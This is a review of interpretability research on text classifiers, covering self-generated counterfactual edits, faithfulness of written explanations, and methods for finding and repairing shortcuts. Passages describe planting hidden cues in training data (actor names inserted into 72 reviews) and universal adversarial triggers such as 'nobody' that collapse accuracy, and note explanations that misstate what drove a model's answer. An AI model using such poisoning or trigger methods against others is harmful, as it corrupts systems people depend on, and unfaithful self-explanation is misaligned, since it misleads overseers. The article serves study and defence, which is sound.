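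To find out why the edits failed, Mayne and colleagues reworded the income task in 50 ways for Llama 3.3 70B. Of its failed edits, 91.4% failed under every wording, so an unstable decision boundary can't explain most of the failures. Poor arithmetic can't explain them either, at least for the reasoning models, which nearly always identified the closest of four cases in a separate test.

The models do not seem to predict their own answers when choosing an edit. In 30 reasoning traces, DeepSeek-R1 70B never explicitly reasoned about how it would classify the edited case, and it often described the classifier as if it were another system. Telling it to predict its own answer for each candidate raised its flip rate on house prices only slightly, from 21.4% to 23.3%.

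A simple program that can query the model would do much better. If only the person's age changes, and the prediction switches once between 17 and 96, the program can find the switch in at most seven queries by halving the range each time.

### Does a larger model know itself better?

Kalyvas and colleagues (September 2026) ran the three-step test on film reviews and on pairs of sentences, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from the other. They used ten models from two families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On average, the flip rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The table averages their results over three ways of asking for the edit.

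| Parameters (billions) | Llama 3, film reviews | Llama 3, sentence pairs | Qwen 2.5, film reviews | Qwen 2.5, sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1.5 | 4% | 20% | 12% | 51% |
| 3 | 46% | 23% | 26% | 64% |
| 7–8 | 90% | 63% | 74% | 84% |
| 14 | – | – | 80% | 87% |
| 32 | – | – | 89% | 94% |
| 70–72 | 89% | 88% | 87% | 94% |

The average doesn't show that results mostly level off as the models get larger. Llama gained nothing on film reviews between 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen gained nothing on either task between 32 and 72 billion. Only Llama's results on sentence pairs were still rising substantially at the largest sizes.

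Mayne and colleagues found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, probably in part because they tested no small models. Four of their models were open, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, and the other three were leading commercial models. Kalyvas and colleagues saw most of the rise in success among smaller models, before it flattened.

The two studies also tested different things. Turning a bad review into a good one mainly requires understanding the task and writing a competent sentence, which tiny models often can't do. Finding the exact age at which a model's own income prediction changes requires knowledge of an arbitrary boundary, which general competence doesn't supply. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived each edit, but they couldn't compare their edits with the smallest ones that would have worked. Their high flip rates are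 therefore more comparable to the 97.1% from the unrestricted request than to the 36.3%.

A third study, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea of a threshold. It measured how much a model's written explanations help others predict its answers. Larger models in the Qwen 3 family gave more helpful explanations, but commercial models showed no clear trend.

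In the earlier study by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, with the basic request and a fresh context, the larger model of a pair did better in 12 of 18 comparisons and the smaller one did better in five. These results contradict the study's text, which says that smaller models tended to flip their answers more often than larger ones.

### Asking for the reasons first

A natural way to try to improve the edits is to have the model list the words behind its prediction and then change only those. Kalyvas and colleagues found that this made the edits look more human. In 15 of 20 combinations of model and task, it produced the highest share of changes to words that human annotators had marked as evidence. They also conclude that it made the edits less faithful, meaning fewer of them flipped the prediction.

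That conclusion depends on the comparison. Averaged over all 20 combinations, the flip rate was 63% when the model listed its reasons first, 62% with the basic request, and 65% when the model could see its original classification while writing the edit. Listing reasons did the clearest harm to the three largest Qwen models on film reviews, where flip rates were 7 to 11 points lower than with the basic request. Results also varied in the study by Dehghanighobadi and colleagues, where listing reasons first lowered Llama 70B's flip rate from 90% to 47% on decisions such as whether to grant a loan, but raised a small Mistral model's from 58% to 86% on sentence pairs. It is safer to say that listing reasons makes an edit look better founded but does not reliably make it change the model's answer.

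### Does the explanation mention the word that mattered?

The converse test starts with an edit known to change the answer and checks whether the model's explanation mentions it. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, 2023) introduced this test for models that give a written reason with each prediction. One model had to classify whether a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument implied the statement "A tall person in a suit". Its answer was "neutral", with the explanation that not all men are tall. When the researchers inserted "blue" before "suit" in the statement, the answer changed to "contradiction", which is reasonable, but the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person" and didn't mention the colour.

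Atanasova and colleagues tested versions of T5, a fairly small language model, on three tasks. For between 31% and 59% of test items, depending on the task and the version, they found at least one inserted word that changed the model's answer but was missing from its explanation. They point out that these figures don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful. The search could try up to 32 insertions per item, and a single omission was enough to count. An inserted word may also have changed the answer indirectly, by shifting the model's attention to another part of the text.

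The test cannot evaluate an explanation when the inserted word doesn't change the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes this limit but still uses the method. Passing the test is also weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model can pass by repeating the entire input as its explanation. Such an explanation always contains the inserted word but does not show which words mattered.

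Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, therefore also counted how often explanations mention inserted words that did not change the answer. One way to combine the two counts is to correlate whether a word changed the answer with whether the explanation mentions it, which gives no credit to explanations that repeat every word.

The correlation can also be misleading, because few random insertions change the answer. Suppose that 14 of 1,000 do. A model that gives short explanations mentions 7 of those 14 words and 49 of the 986 that didn't change the answer, which gives a correlation of 0.23. A model that gives long explanations mentions 13 of the 14 and 296 of the 986, and its correlation is only 0.16. The second model mentions nearly every word that mattered, but its score is lower because it also mentions many that didn't.

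Siegel and colleagues' preferred measure, F-AUROC, doesn't depend on how rare the influential words are. They ask each model for explanations of several lengths and plot the share of influential words the model mentions against the share of harmless words it mentions. The area under the curve is 0.5 if mentions carry no information about which words are influential and 1 if they separate the two kinds of word perfectly.

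Researchers applied insertion tests to 75 models from 13 families. Scores rose with accuracy on the task, and larger models within a family did better, but even a large model could leave a decisive word out of its explanation. Qwen2.5 72B was given a description of an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building. It assigned 99.8% probability to the answer that the description left open whether the man was outdoors, and its explanation was that he might be sweeping inside. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it assigned 93.8% probability to the answer that he was outdoors, and its explanation was that sweeping the ground implies this. Both explanations relied on the sweeping, and the second never mentioned "greyish". The dataset labels the man as outdoors, so the inserted word happened to make the model's answer correct.

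The upward trend may not extend to cases where a model has an incentive to hide what it relies on. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense tasks, where the reason a person would find convincing is often the actual reason for the model's answer.

### Do these explanations help anyone predict the model?

An explanation that omits a word or misplaces the boundary can still help its reader predict what the model will do. Word highlights mostly failed to help people do this, and written explanations seem to do little better. In Hong and Roth's study, GPT-4's explanations of its answers to yes-or-no questions made people much more confident in predicting its answers to altered versions, but barely more accurate. Hong and Roth count the two-point rise in accuracy as a gain, but with about 700 predictions in each phase, it could easily be due to chance.

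Participants' accuracy depended more on the kind of alteration than on the explanation. Before seeing any explanation, participants were right 82% of the time when the new question replaced a word such as "all" with "some", but only 36% of the time when it reversed an assumption in the original. Explanations raised these figures to 84% and 40%.

The participants' notes suggest why the explanations helped so little. An explanation was useful when it stated a rule that also covered the new question, but often the new question changed a condition that the explanation hadn't addressed. In other cases, a convincing detail misled participants. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs. A participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger, and abandoned a correct prediction.

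Language models acting as judges gained far more from the explanations than people did. Averaged over explanations from three models, the weaker judge's accuracy rose by about 31 points and the stronger judge's by about 15. The judges could decline to guess, so some of this gain may come from answering more often. When the stand-in judge and the human participants made predictions on the same items, they agreed only about 60% of the time, so a judge's improvement is poor evidence that people would improve too.

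The same caution applies to the most favourable result, which comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases. Most were descriptions of real people, such as two patients who differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted the answer to the second case, with and without the explanation of the first. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

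$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

Here $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. If an explanation raises it from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, by between 4 and 11 percentage points, and the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

But between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and cited a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved, although anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

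A model's own explanation was also slightly more useful, by 1.7 to 4.3 points of gain, than one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Mayne, Kang and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some private knowledge of themselves.

Karvonen and colleagues looked for such knowledge in a different way and found none. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models to answer whether a given edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. They also trained each model to answer the same questions about the other. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. The two results may be compatible, since a small advantage in explaining an answer need not make a model better at predicting the effect of an edit.

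Qwen3.5, a model with 397 billion parameters, predicted its own behaviour better after training on experiments it had run on itself, even for kinds of prompt that weren't in the training data. It did almost as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted Qwen's behaviour from the conversation alone. However, neither this study nor the one with 18 models involved asking models for a minimal edit. The newest model in the study that did is o3, from 2025, so it is unclear how well the leading models of late 2026 would do.

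Answering yes or no about a proposed edit is also easier than thinking of one. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations of their behaviour as well, and had other language models use these to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations often contained very confident but wrong claims about what a specific edit would do.

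## Do explanations reveal faults that nobody was looking for?

A claim about the effect of a particular edit is easy to check, but somebody has to think of the edit first. A developer who suspects that a sentiment classifier relies on actors' names can inspect explanations of reviews that mention actors, or swap the names and measure the effect. Without that suspicion, the developer has to notice something odd among thousands of highlighted words.

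Even confirming a suspected fault can be difficult. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows four explanations of one BERT prediction on a film review that contains the word "eastwood". One gradient method gave the name the highest score in the review, integrated gradients put it in the middle, and LIME gave it the lowest. Someone checking whether names affect the classifier's predictions wouldn't know which explanation to trust.

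Discovering an unsuspected shortcut is harder because the developer also has to come across a text that contains the cue. If the cue occurs in 0.3% of texts, a random sample of 50 explanations has only a 14% chance of covering such a text. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 1,000 explanations.

### Planting a false cue

Nobody knows every shortcut that an ordinary classifier has learned, so researchers test explanation methods by planting one. Bastings and colleagues used short film reviews, long film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of existing texts into which they had inserted made-up tokens. The labels of these copies depended only on the inserted tokens, in one of three ways:

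- single token: one token means label 0 and another means label 1
- token in context: the same tokens decide the label, but only if a third token is also present
- ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first decides the label

The researchers then checked that the classifiers had learned the shortcut. On new texts whose labels depended only on the planted tokens, classifiers trained with the shortcut were at least 99.7% accurate, while classifiers trained on the original data got 50%. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points on average, so a standard test would not have exposed the fault.

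A good explanation should rank the planted tokens first. For a shortcut with $k$ tokens, the score is the share of planted tokens among the $k$ highest-ranked ones, averaged over the test texts. These are the scores on long film reviews:

| Method | BERT: single / in context / ordered | LSTM: single / in context / ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 99% / 87% / 96% | 100% / 50% / 52% |
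| Gradient times input | 59% / 35% / 50% | 100% / 35% / 81% |
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 59% / 35% / 50% | 99% / 67% / 80% |
| Integrated gradients, placeholder-word baseline | 99% / 62% / 61% | 100% / 71% / 79% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 99% / 77% / 71% | 100% / 66% / 80% |

Gradient size, which Redwood's tool also used for its highlights, worked best for BERT but did poorly on two-token shortcuts in the LSTM. A method's success on single-token shortcuts was also a poor predictor of its success on two-token ones.

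Small technical choices mattered as much as the choice of method. Using BERT's padding token instead of its mask token as the baseline for integrated gradients cut the single-token score from 99% to 28%. Averaging the gradient's values instead of taking its overall size gave BERT scores of only 34% to 46% across all the datasets and shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues recommend using the gradient's size to find simple word shortcuts in BERT. However, they trained each classifier only once, and the gradient's size doesn't show which label a word favours.

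The planted tokens were also unusually easy to find, because they appeared in at least a sixth of the training examples and, in the right combination, always determined the label. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a subtler cue in a GPT-2 model adapted to classify film reviews. They inserted one actor's name into positive reviews and another's into negative ones, altering only 72 of about 25,000 training reviews. Swapping the "negative" actor into positive reviews cut accuracy on them from 84% to 54%, and swapping the "positive" actor into negative reviews cut it from 70% to 33%.

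The researchers then tested whether explanations scored the planted name differently from a random name in the same place. LIME separated the two better than integrated gradients did. A new method, Head-based Token Attribution, matched LIME on one measure of separation and produced a wider gap between the scores. It uses attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between words. Some heads responded to the planted name and pushed GPT-2 towards a label before the model had processed the rest of the review. The method needs one run of the model, compared with 3,000 for LIME. However, it may highlight a final full stop if the model has gathered information from the whole sentence there.

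This experiment tests whether explanations can confirm a suspected fault, since the researchers already knew to compare names. In the experiment by Bastings and colleagues, someone who didn't expect the cue could also notice it at the top of the ranking, but only because every test text contained it.

Explanations can also give a high score to a word that the classifier doesn't use. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) tests for this by inserting an irrelevant word, such as "peach", into 95% of the test sentences with one label, but into none of the training sentences. The classifier can't have learned the association, so a high score for "peach" looks like a false alarm. But a classifier may respond to a word that carried no information in training, so checking this requires deleting the word and measuring the effect.

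### When the developer does not know the cue

The best-known study of unknown shortcuts, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), used image classifiers trained on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. The researchers planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every cue and class.

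The researchers then measured how closely each explanation matched an ideal one that highlights only the cue, on a scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with the tag, integrated gradients scored 0.67 on the faulty model but also 0.46 on the sound one. For dogs, the plain gradient scored 0.71 on the faulty model and 0.76 on the sound one. This suggests that an explanation that highlights the cue is only weak evidence that the model relies on it. The theorem about SHAP and integrated gradients implies that low attributions can't rule out a shortcut.

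To imitate a developer who doesn't know the cue, Adebayo and colleagues compared explanations from faulty and sound models on images without the tag. If the explanations look alike, the developer will have no sign of the fault. The researchers conclude that the attribution methods fail this test, but their figures are less clear. For three of the four methods, the similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which they classify as weak, so the explanations did differ. This difference may not help a developer, who usually has no sound model for comparison. Two separately trained networks can also produce different explanations for harmless reasons.

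*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) concludes, more favourably, that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. However, Adebayo and colleagues found that every attribution method performed poorly when the cue was a blurred background, even if the researchers knew about it. The closest equivalent in text is probably a property of the whole text, such as its length or style, which no highlighted word can show. Adebayo and colleagues caution that their results may not extend beyond images.

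### Searching for words that work in any text

An attack can search for a shortcut without needing a text that contains it. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for a word or short sequence that pushes a model towards one answer when added to almost any text. Their search starts by putting "the" in front of every text in a batch. Much as HotFlip does, it then uses the gradient, averaged over the batch, to estimate how replacing "the" with each word in the vocabulary would change the result. It tests the most promising candidates, keeps the best and repeats the process.

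The researchers applied this to models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models were right on about 90% of pairs in which the second sentence did follow. Adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy to 0.5% or less on all three models, including one that the search had not used. One of the models labelled 99.43% of these altered pairs as contradictions. Adding "championship" instead also cut accuracy below 1% on all three.

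Many of these flips aren't valid adversarial examples, because adding "nobody" may garble a sentence or change its correct label. The better evidence of a fault comes from the training data. Wallace and colleagues ranked words by how strongly each one goes with a label, using pointwise mutual information:

$$\text{PMI}(w, y) = \log \frac{P(w, y)}{P(w)\,P(y)}$$

$P(w, y)$ is the share of examples that have both the word $w$ and the label $y$. "Nobody" ranked highest for contradiction. The researchers also took other high-ranking words straight from the data and added them to sentences. "No" cut one model's accuracy to 2.26% and "tv" to 1.45%. The "tv" result is more revealing because the word doesn't negate anything. Counting words would have exposed the pattern in the data, but only the edits show that the models had learned to use it.

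Some triggers are much harder to interpret. When obvious sentiment words were excluded, the search found the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. This shows a developer that the classifier is fragile, but not which pattern to remove. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) showed that triggers can also look natural to readers, and *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) has the same aim.

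A trigger search can't find every shortcut. Models that compare two sentences tend to decide that one follows from the other if they share many words. A fixed trigger can't exploit this, because the words that would increase the overlap differ for each pair. This probably explains why triggers cut accuracy on contradictions by only 8 to 19 points on average. Word highlights also show overlap poorly, because it is a relation between two sentences.

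Explanations of single predictions can reveal cues that depend on their context. In ordinary film reviews, for example, the method by Eshuijs and colleagues was better than LIME and integrated gradients at picking out ratings such as "4/10", but that shortcut was already known. A trigger search covers the whole vocabulary and measures the effect on many texts, but it returns only the strongest candidates. None of these studies tried both approaches on the same planted cue.

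*DISCO* (Zhang, Setty and colleagues, 2024) searches the training data for frequent phrases that go with a particular prediction, then pastes each one into texts on which the classifier is undecided. It keeps a phrase if the average probability of that prediction is then above 0.7. In one set of film reviews, this reduced 350 frequent phrases to 154 rules, including one that "because he's" makes BERT predict "negative".

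DISCO found planted phrases in three of four datasets when they occurred in 80% of the training texts and appeared with the same label 90% of the time. It can miss rarer cues because it ignores phrases that occur in too few texts, with a minimum that ranges from 20 to 200 depending on the dataset. A minimum of 100 would exclude the actors' names that misled GPT-2. Pasting phrases also produces broken sentences, such as "this film s not without style", so the classifier may be responding partly to the bad grammar.

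Two studies from August 2026 automate the search in other ways. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* uses attributions to choose which words to edit, and the resulting failures showed that the models relied too much on names and topical keywords. *UNMASK* uses a language model to propose suspicious patterns, each with a small program that checks whether a text contains it.

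### Concepts that go with errors

Sparse autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activations into a list of concepts, could reveal patterns that don't depend on a particular word. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that links such concepts to a classifier's mistakes. The paper's example is a BERT model that sorts news into world, sports, business, and science and technology. The autoencoder has 6,144 features, each meant to represent one concept, and eight are active for each token.

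For each feature, SAEfarer collects the texts that activate it and compares their correct labels with the classifier's predictions. A developer can rank the features by, for example, the share of these texts that are about technology but that the classifier labels as business. Other rankings show which features are associated with errors of any kind. Clicking on a feature shows the passages that activate it most strongly, and the developer can type in new text to see whether it also activates the feature.

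The researchers point out that a high rank doesn't show that the concept caused the errors. Some features will also rank high by chance. If a classifier gets 10% of texts wrong, a feature active in only five texts has a 0.9% chance of coinciding with three or more errors, so among thousands of such features, some will do so by chance. SAEfarer shows how often each feature is active, so a user can discount the rare ones.

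Researchers disagree about whether these features are better than simpler tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) built classifiers from the features for 113 yes-or-no tasks and compared them with standard methods that use the model's activations directly. When they added the feature-based classifiers to a choice of five standard methods, average performance fell slightly. The features also didn't help when training data were scarce, unbalanced or wrongly labelled.

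The features exposed an unexpected shortcut in a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. One feature separated the two groups fairly well but responded mainly to punctuation. The researchers looked at the texts and found that ChatGPT's were more likely to end in a full stop and the human texts in a space. They then applied an ordinary logistic regression to 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

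Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that the simpler method could have led them to the same discovery. That is plausible, but by then they knew what to look for. A fair comparison would give each method to people who don't know about the shortcut.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the negative results mostly concern known concepts, such as detecting whether a text mentions dogs, and that sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering unknown ones. Errors in a feature do less harm in discovery, because once someone has named the concept, they can test it directly on the texts. The main support comes from an earlier study by the same five researchers, in which autoencoder features produced better hypotheses about questions such as which headlines attract readers than language-model prompts or topic models did.

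That study looked for patterns in data rather than faults in a classifier. Peng and colleagues list discovering illegitimate cues in models as a future use. The punctuation case also doesn't fit neatly into their division, since a standard method could recover the shortcut even though it was unknown.

### What people did with these tools

Most of this evidence comes from experiments without users. Adebayo and colleagues are the main exception. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants were warned about possible false cues and others were not. The table gives median ratings from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely):

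| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (attributions) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV (concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no explanation led people to reject the faulty model. The explanations did make them more doubtful, lowering the median from 4 to 3, and the paper marks these results as statistically significant. Only people who received both a warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. TCAV measures reliance on concepts that someone specified in advance, so it is better suited to confirming a suspicion than to finding an unexpected fault.

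Zhang and colleagues asked four machine-learning developers to judge whether each of DISCO's rules was a bad reason for a prediction. The developers agreed completely on one dataset, where rules included meaningless strings of punctuation. For an LSTM trained on short film reviews, they agreed no more than expected by chance. Those rules were very short. One linked "n't" to negative reviews, which could be a shortcut or a reasonable clue. The study didn't test whether the rules helped anyone find or repair a fault.

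In SAEfarer's pilot study, five doctoral students who already knew about sparse autoencoders explored the news classifier for 30 minutes and gave the tool an average usability score of 79 out of 100. Some found features with high error rates but couldn't tell from the short passages on screen whether the classifier or the dataset's label was wrong. Others found features with no clear meaning. Kerrigan and colleagues didn't plant a fault for the students to find or include a group working without the tool, so the study shows that experts can use SAEfarer, but not that it helps them discover shortcuts.

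## How should a suspected fault be tested and repaired?

A highlighted name or an odd concept gives a developer something to suspect. To find out whether the suspicion is right, the developer has to turn it into a claim about a pattern, such as "the detector treats any mention of a spouse as a sign of a fake review". The evidence so far supports a procedure with five steps:

1. Define the pattern so precisely that a program can tell whether a text contains it.
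2. Edit the pattern out of many texts without changing their correct labels.
3. Measure how far the classifier's probabilities move, and compare this with the effect of similar edits that leave the pattern in place.
4. If the classifier relies on the pattern, repair it, for example by retraining.
5. Attack the repaired classifier again, using methods that played no part in the repair.

The pattern to test can come from an explanation or any other source. *UNMASK*, which automates most of this procedure, uses a language model to identify suspect patterns from the training texts, without any explanation of the classifier.

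### Writing a suspicion as code

The main test of the method used MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. GPT-4o read 5,000 of these pairs in small batches, without their labels. It proposed superficial patterns and wrote a line of Python to detect each one. The code for negation, for example, checks whether the second sentence contains any of 21 words such as "not" and "never".

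GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns, and 172 remained after the pipeline removed duplicates and faulty code. The next filter used the odds ratio to measure how strongly each pattern was associated with a particular label. For example, when the first sentence contains "always", "all" or "every" and the second contains "never", "none" or "no", 83% of the pairs are contradictions, so the odds of a contradiction are about 5 to 1. For the other pairs the odds are about 1 to 2, so the odds ratio is about 10. A pattern passed if its ratio was at least 1.5, both on the first set of pairs and on pairs the filter had not yet used. The ten patterns with the best combined scores for strength, precision and frequency went on to the next stage.

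This only shows that a pattern is informative in the data. To check the classifiers, the researchers first looked at pairs where a pattern points to the wrong label. A classifier that relies on the pattern should choose that label unusually often. BERT and RoBERTa both did so for all ten patterns. But such pairs may also be misleading in other ways, so the researchers then tested edits.

### Editing the pattern out

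GPT-4o rewrote each pair to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The pattern's own code confirmed that it was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the label of the new pair without being told what it should be. If a rewrite failed either check, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. For each accepted rewrite, the researchers measured the change in the probability of the label $y$ that goes with the pattern:

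$$\Delta p = p(y \mid x_{\text{edited}}) - p(y \mid x)$$

They counted a pattern as used if this probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall was significant at the 0.01 level. By this standard BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. A selection:

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Pairs tested | Average change, BERT | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
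| More than two shared words | follows | 3.5 | 106 | −15.0 | both |
| Second sentence over 1.5 times as long as the first | neither | 3.3 | 93 | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in the second sentence | contradicts | 2.9 | 421 | −7.9 | both |
| Words like "all" in one sentence, words like "never" in the other | contradicts | 8.1 | 47 | −10.1 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the first, "never" or "always" in the second | contradicts | 3.4 | 75 | −6.7 | BERT |
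| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | contradicts | 10.0 | 27 | −7.4 | neither |

*UNMASK* presents the last row as evidence that a high odds ratio doesn't guarantee that a model uses a pattern. This is a weak example for BERT, because removing the pattern lowered the probability more than removing the one in the row above, which counts as used. The difference is that this pattern is rare, so only 27 pairs were available. The researchers put the chance of detecting an effect of this size at 34%, and it is nearer 15% at the 0.01 level the pipeline requires. About 120 pairs would have raised the chance to 80%.

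The rare pattern is almost entirely contained in the pattern two rows above it, which BERT did use. It would be odd if BERT responded to the broader pattern but not the narrower one. The broader pattern illustrates the intended point better, because it has an odds ratio of 8 and removing it moved RoBERTa by less than 3 points.

### How good were the edits?

A graduate-level reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites, half from MNLI and half from CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. The original label still applied to 94 of them, and 98 no longer contained the pattern. Among the 50 MNLI sentence pairs, the label still applied to 45.

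An error rate of one in ten matters when the effects are this small. Suppose a tenth of the rewrites turned a contradiction into a neutral pair, and BERT correctly lowered its probability of "contradiction" by 80 points each time. The average would then fall by 8 points even if BERT used no shortcut. The five doubtful rewrites were borderline, such as "never" softened to "rarely", so the true distortion is probably smaller. RoBERTa provides a partial control, because label errors should have affected both models. It was tested on the same rewrites, and its predictions hardly changed on those for three of the patterns.

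*UNMASK* compares each rewrite only with its own original, so GPT-4o's phrasing could have caused some of the measured fall. A proper control would rewrite the same texts just as heavily but leave the pattern in.

Rewrites also often removed several patterns at once. In one pair about temples in Nepal, the first sentence contained "all" twice and the second contained "neither" and "no one". A single rewrite removed four of the ten patterns, and the pipeline attributed the result to each of them. The researchers acknowledge that the measured change is therefore an upper limit on what any one pattern contributes. For toxic comments, they also ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and preserved the others. On BERT, nine of the ten patterns passed this test, and interjections failed.

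### Why did sentiment words seem not to matter?

*UNMASK* also applied the pipeline to film reviews and found patterns such as containing "stupid" or "terrible". Thirteen patterns occurred in enough reviews to test, and BERT used none of them by the same standard. Removing them changed the probability by an average of only 0.26 points in short reviews and 0.67 in long ones. *UNMASK* treats this as a success, since sentiment words are legitimate evidence and the method is meant to flag only shortcuts. It also concludes that these are patterns "models have learned to ignore".

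That conclusion doesn't follow because BERT, like the detector that looks for "luxury" or "elegant", could rely heavily on "terrible" and still give the same answer without it when the rest of the review is just as damning. A rewrite that removes "terrible" but keeps the review negative must express the criticism in some other way, and long reviews usually contain plenty of other criticism already.

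One of the repair experiments suggests that this is what happened. The researchers erased the directions linked to eight of these patterns from BERT's internal representation, and its accuracy on long reviews fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The erasure probably removed much more than the listed words, so it can't show how much any one of them matters, but the drop is hard to explain if the model ignores them.

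The result does support the narrower claim that BERT's prediction doesn't change when these words are taken out but the sentiment remains, which is often what a developer needs to know. Finding out whether BERT uses these words at all would require removing every sentiment word from the review, which would leave its label unclear.

The same redundancy could hide a real shortcut when a text contains two cues and the test removes only one. Removing both exposes the shortcut but doesn't show how much each cue contributed. Removing each cue separately and then both together solves both problems but requires more rewrites.

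People also still have to judge which patterns count as shortcuts. In toxic comments, the largest fall (67 points) came after removing insults such as "idiot", along with any other listed patterns in the same comment. Most people would call an insult good evidence of toxicity, but not a mention of someone's religion, for which the fall was 43 points.

### Repairing the classifier

Once a pattern exists as code, a program can find every training text that contains it. The repair that worked best on sentence pairs trains the classifier together with a small model that sees only which patterns are present. During training, their probabilities are multiplied:

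$$p(y \mid x) \propto p_{\text{main}}(y \mid x) \; p_{\text{patterns}}(y \mid x)$$

The small model already gets the easy examples right, so the main classifier gains little by learning the same patterns and has to use other evidence. The small model is discarded afterwards. The best version also gives more weight to training examples whose pattern and label rarely occur together.

The researchers tested the repair on HANS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words. In half of the pairs, the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, so a model that relies on word overlap gets about 50%. BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa was already at 74.5% and gained 4.1 points.

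BERT still failed on many of the pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Its accuracy on these pairs rose from 10% to 55% when the second sentence just rearranged words from the first, but only from 1% to 19% when the second sentence was an unbroken stretch of the first.

Much of the gain was possible without the elaborate search for patterns. When the researchers applied a slightly simpler version of the same repair to ten words strongly associated with one label, BERT reached 60.5% on HANS. With the full set of patterns, that repair reached 63.8%. The comparison is rough because the word list had only one training run and results varied widely between runs.

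For toxic comments, the repair that worked best was retraining only the classifier's last layer on data in which each pattern appeared equally often with each label. This raised accuracy on the worst of 16 groups (one of the 16 was toxic comments that mention Christians) from 59.0% to 71.8%. An earlier study that used hand-labelled groups had reached 70.1%. On sentence pairs, however, retraining the last layer did not improve results on HANS and lowered BERT's score on ordinary pairs by 3.4 points.

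After the repairs, the researchers measured BERT's reliance on the patterns again, using rewrites they had kept out of training. Retraining the last layer had reduced the average change in the prediction by 62%, compared with 52% for the small-model method, but it had failed to help on HANS. A developer who checked only whether the original edits still moved the prediction would therefore have chosen the wrong repair.

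*UNMASK* is cheap, at about $10 in fees for one run on sentence pairs, but it can find only patterns that someone can write as a line of code, which mostly excludes topic, tone and style. Someone could still come to suspect a pattern of that kind from an explanation or from reading the texts, but testing it would require a human or a language model to decide whether an edit had removed the pattern.

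### Letting people switch off what looks irrelevant

Explanations can play a larger part in repair if people use them to decide which parts of a classifier to disable. *FIND* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni, 2020) tested this on small convolutional networks, an older type of classifier that looks for short sequences of words. For each of a network's 30 internal features, ten online workers saw a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most strongly and said which class the phrases suggested. If the majority disagreed with how the network used a feature, the researchers switched that feature off and retrained the last layer.

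An initial study tested whether people's relevance judgements were meaningful. Switching off the ten features that people rated most relevant hurt the network's performance much more than switching off the ten they rated least relevant. The edits in *UNMASK* lacked this kind of control.

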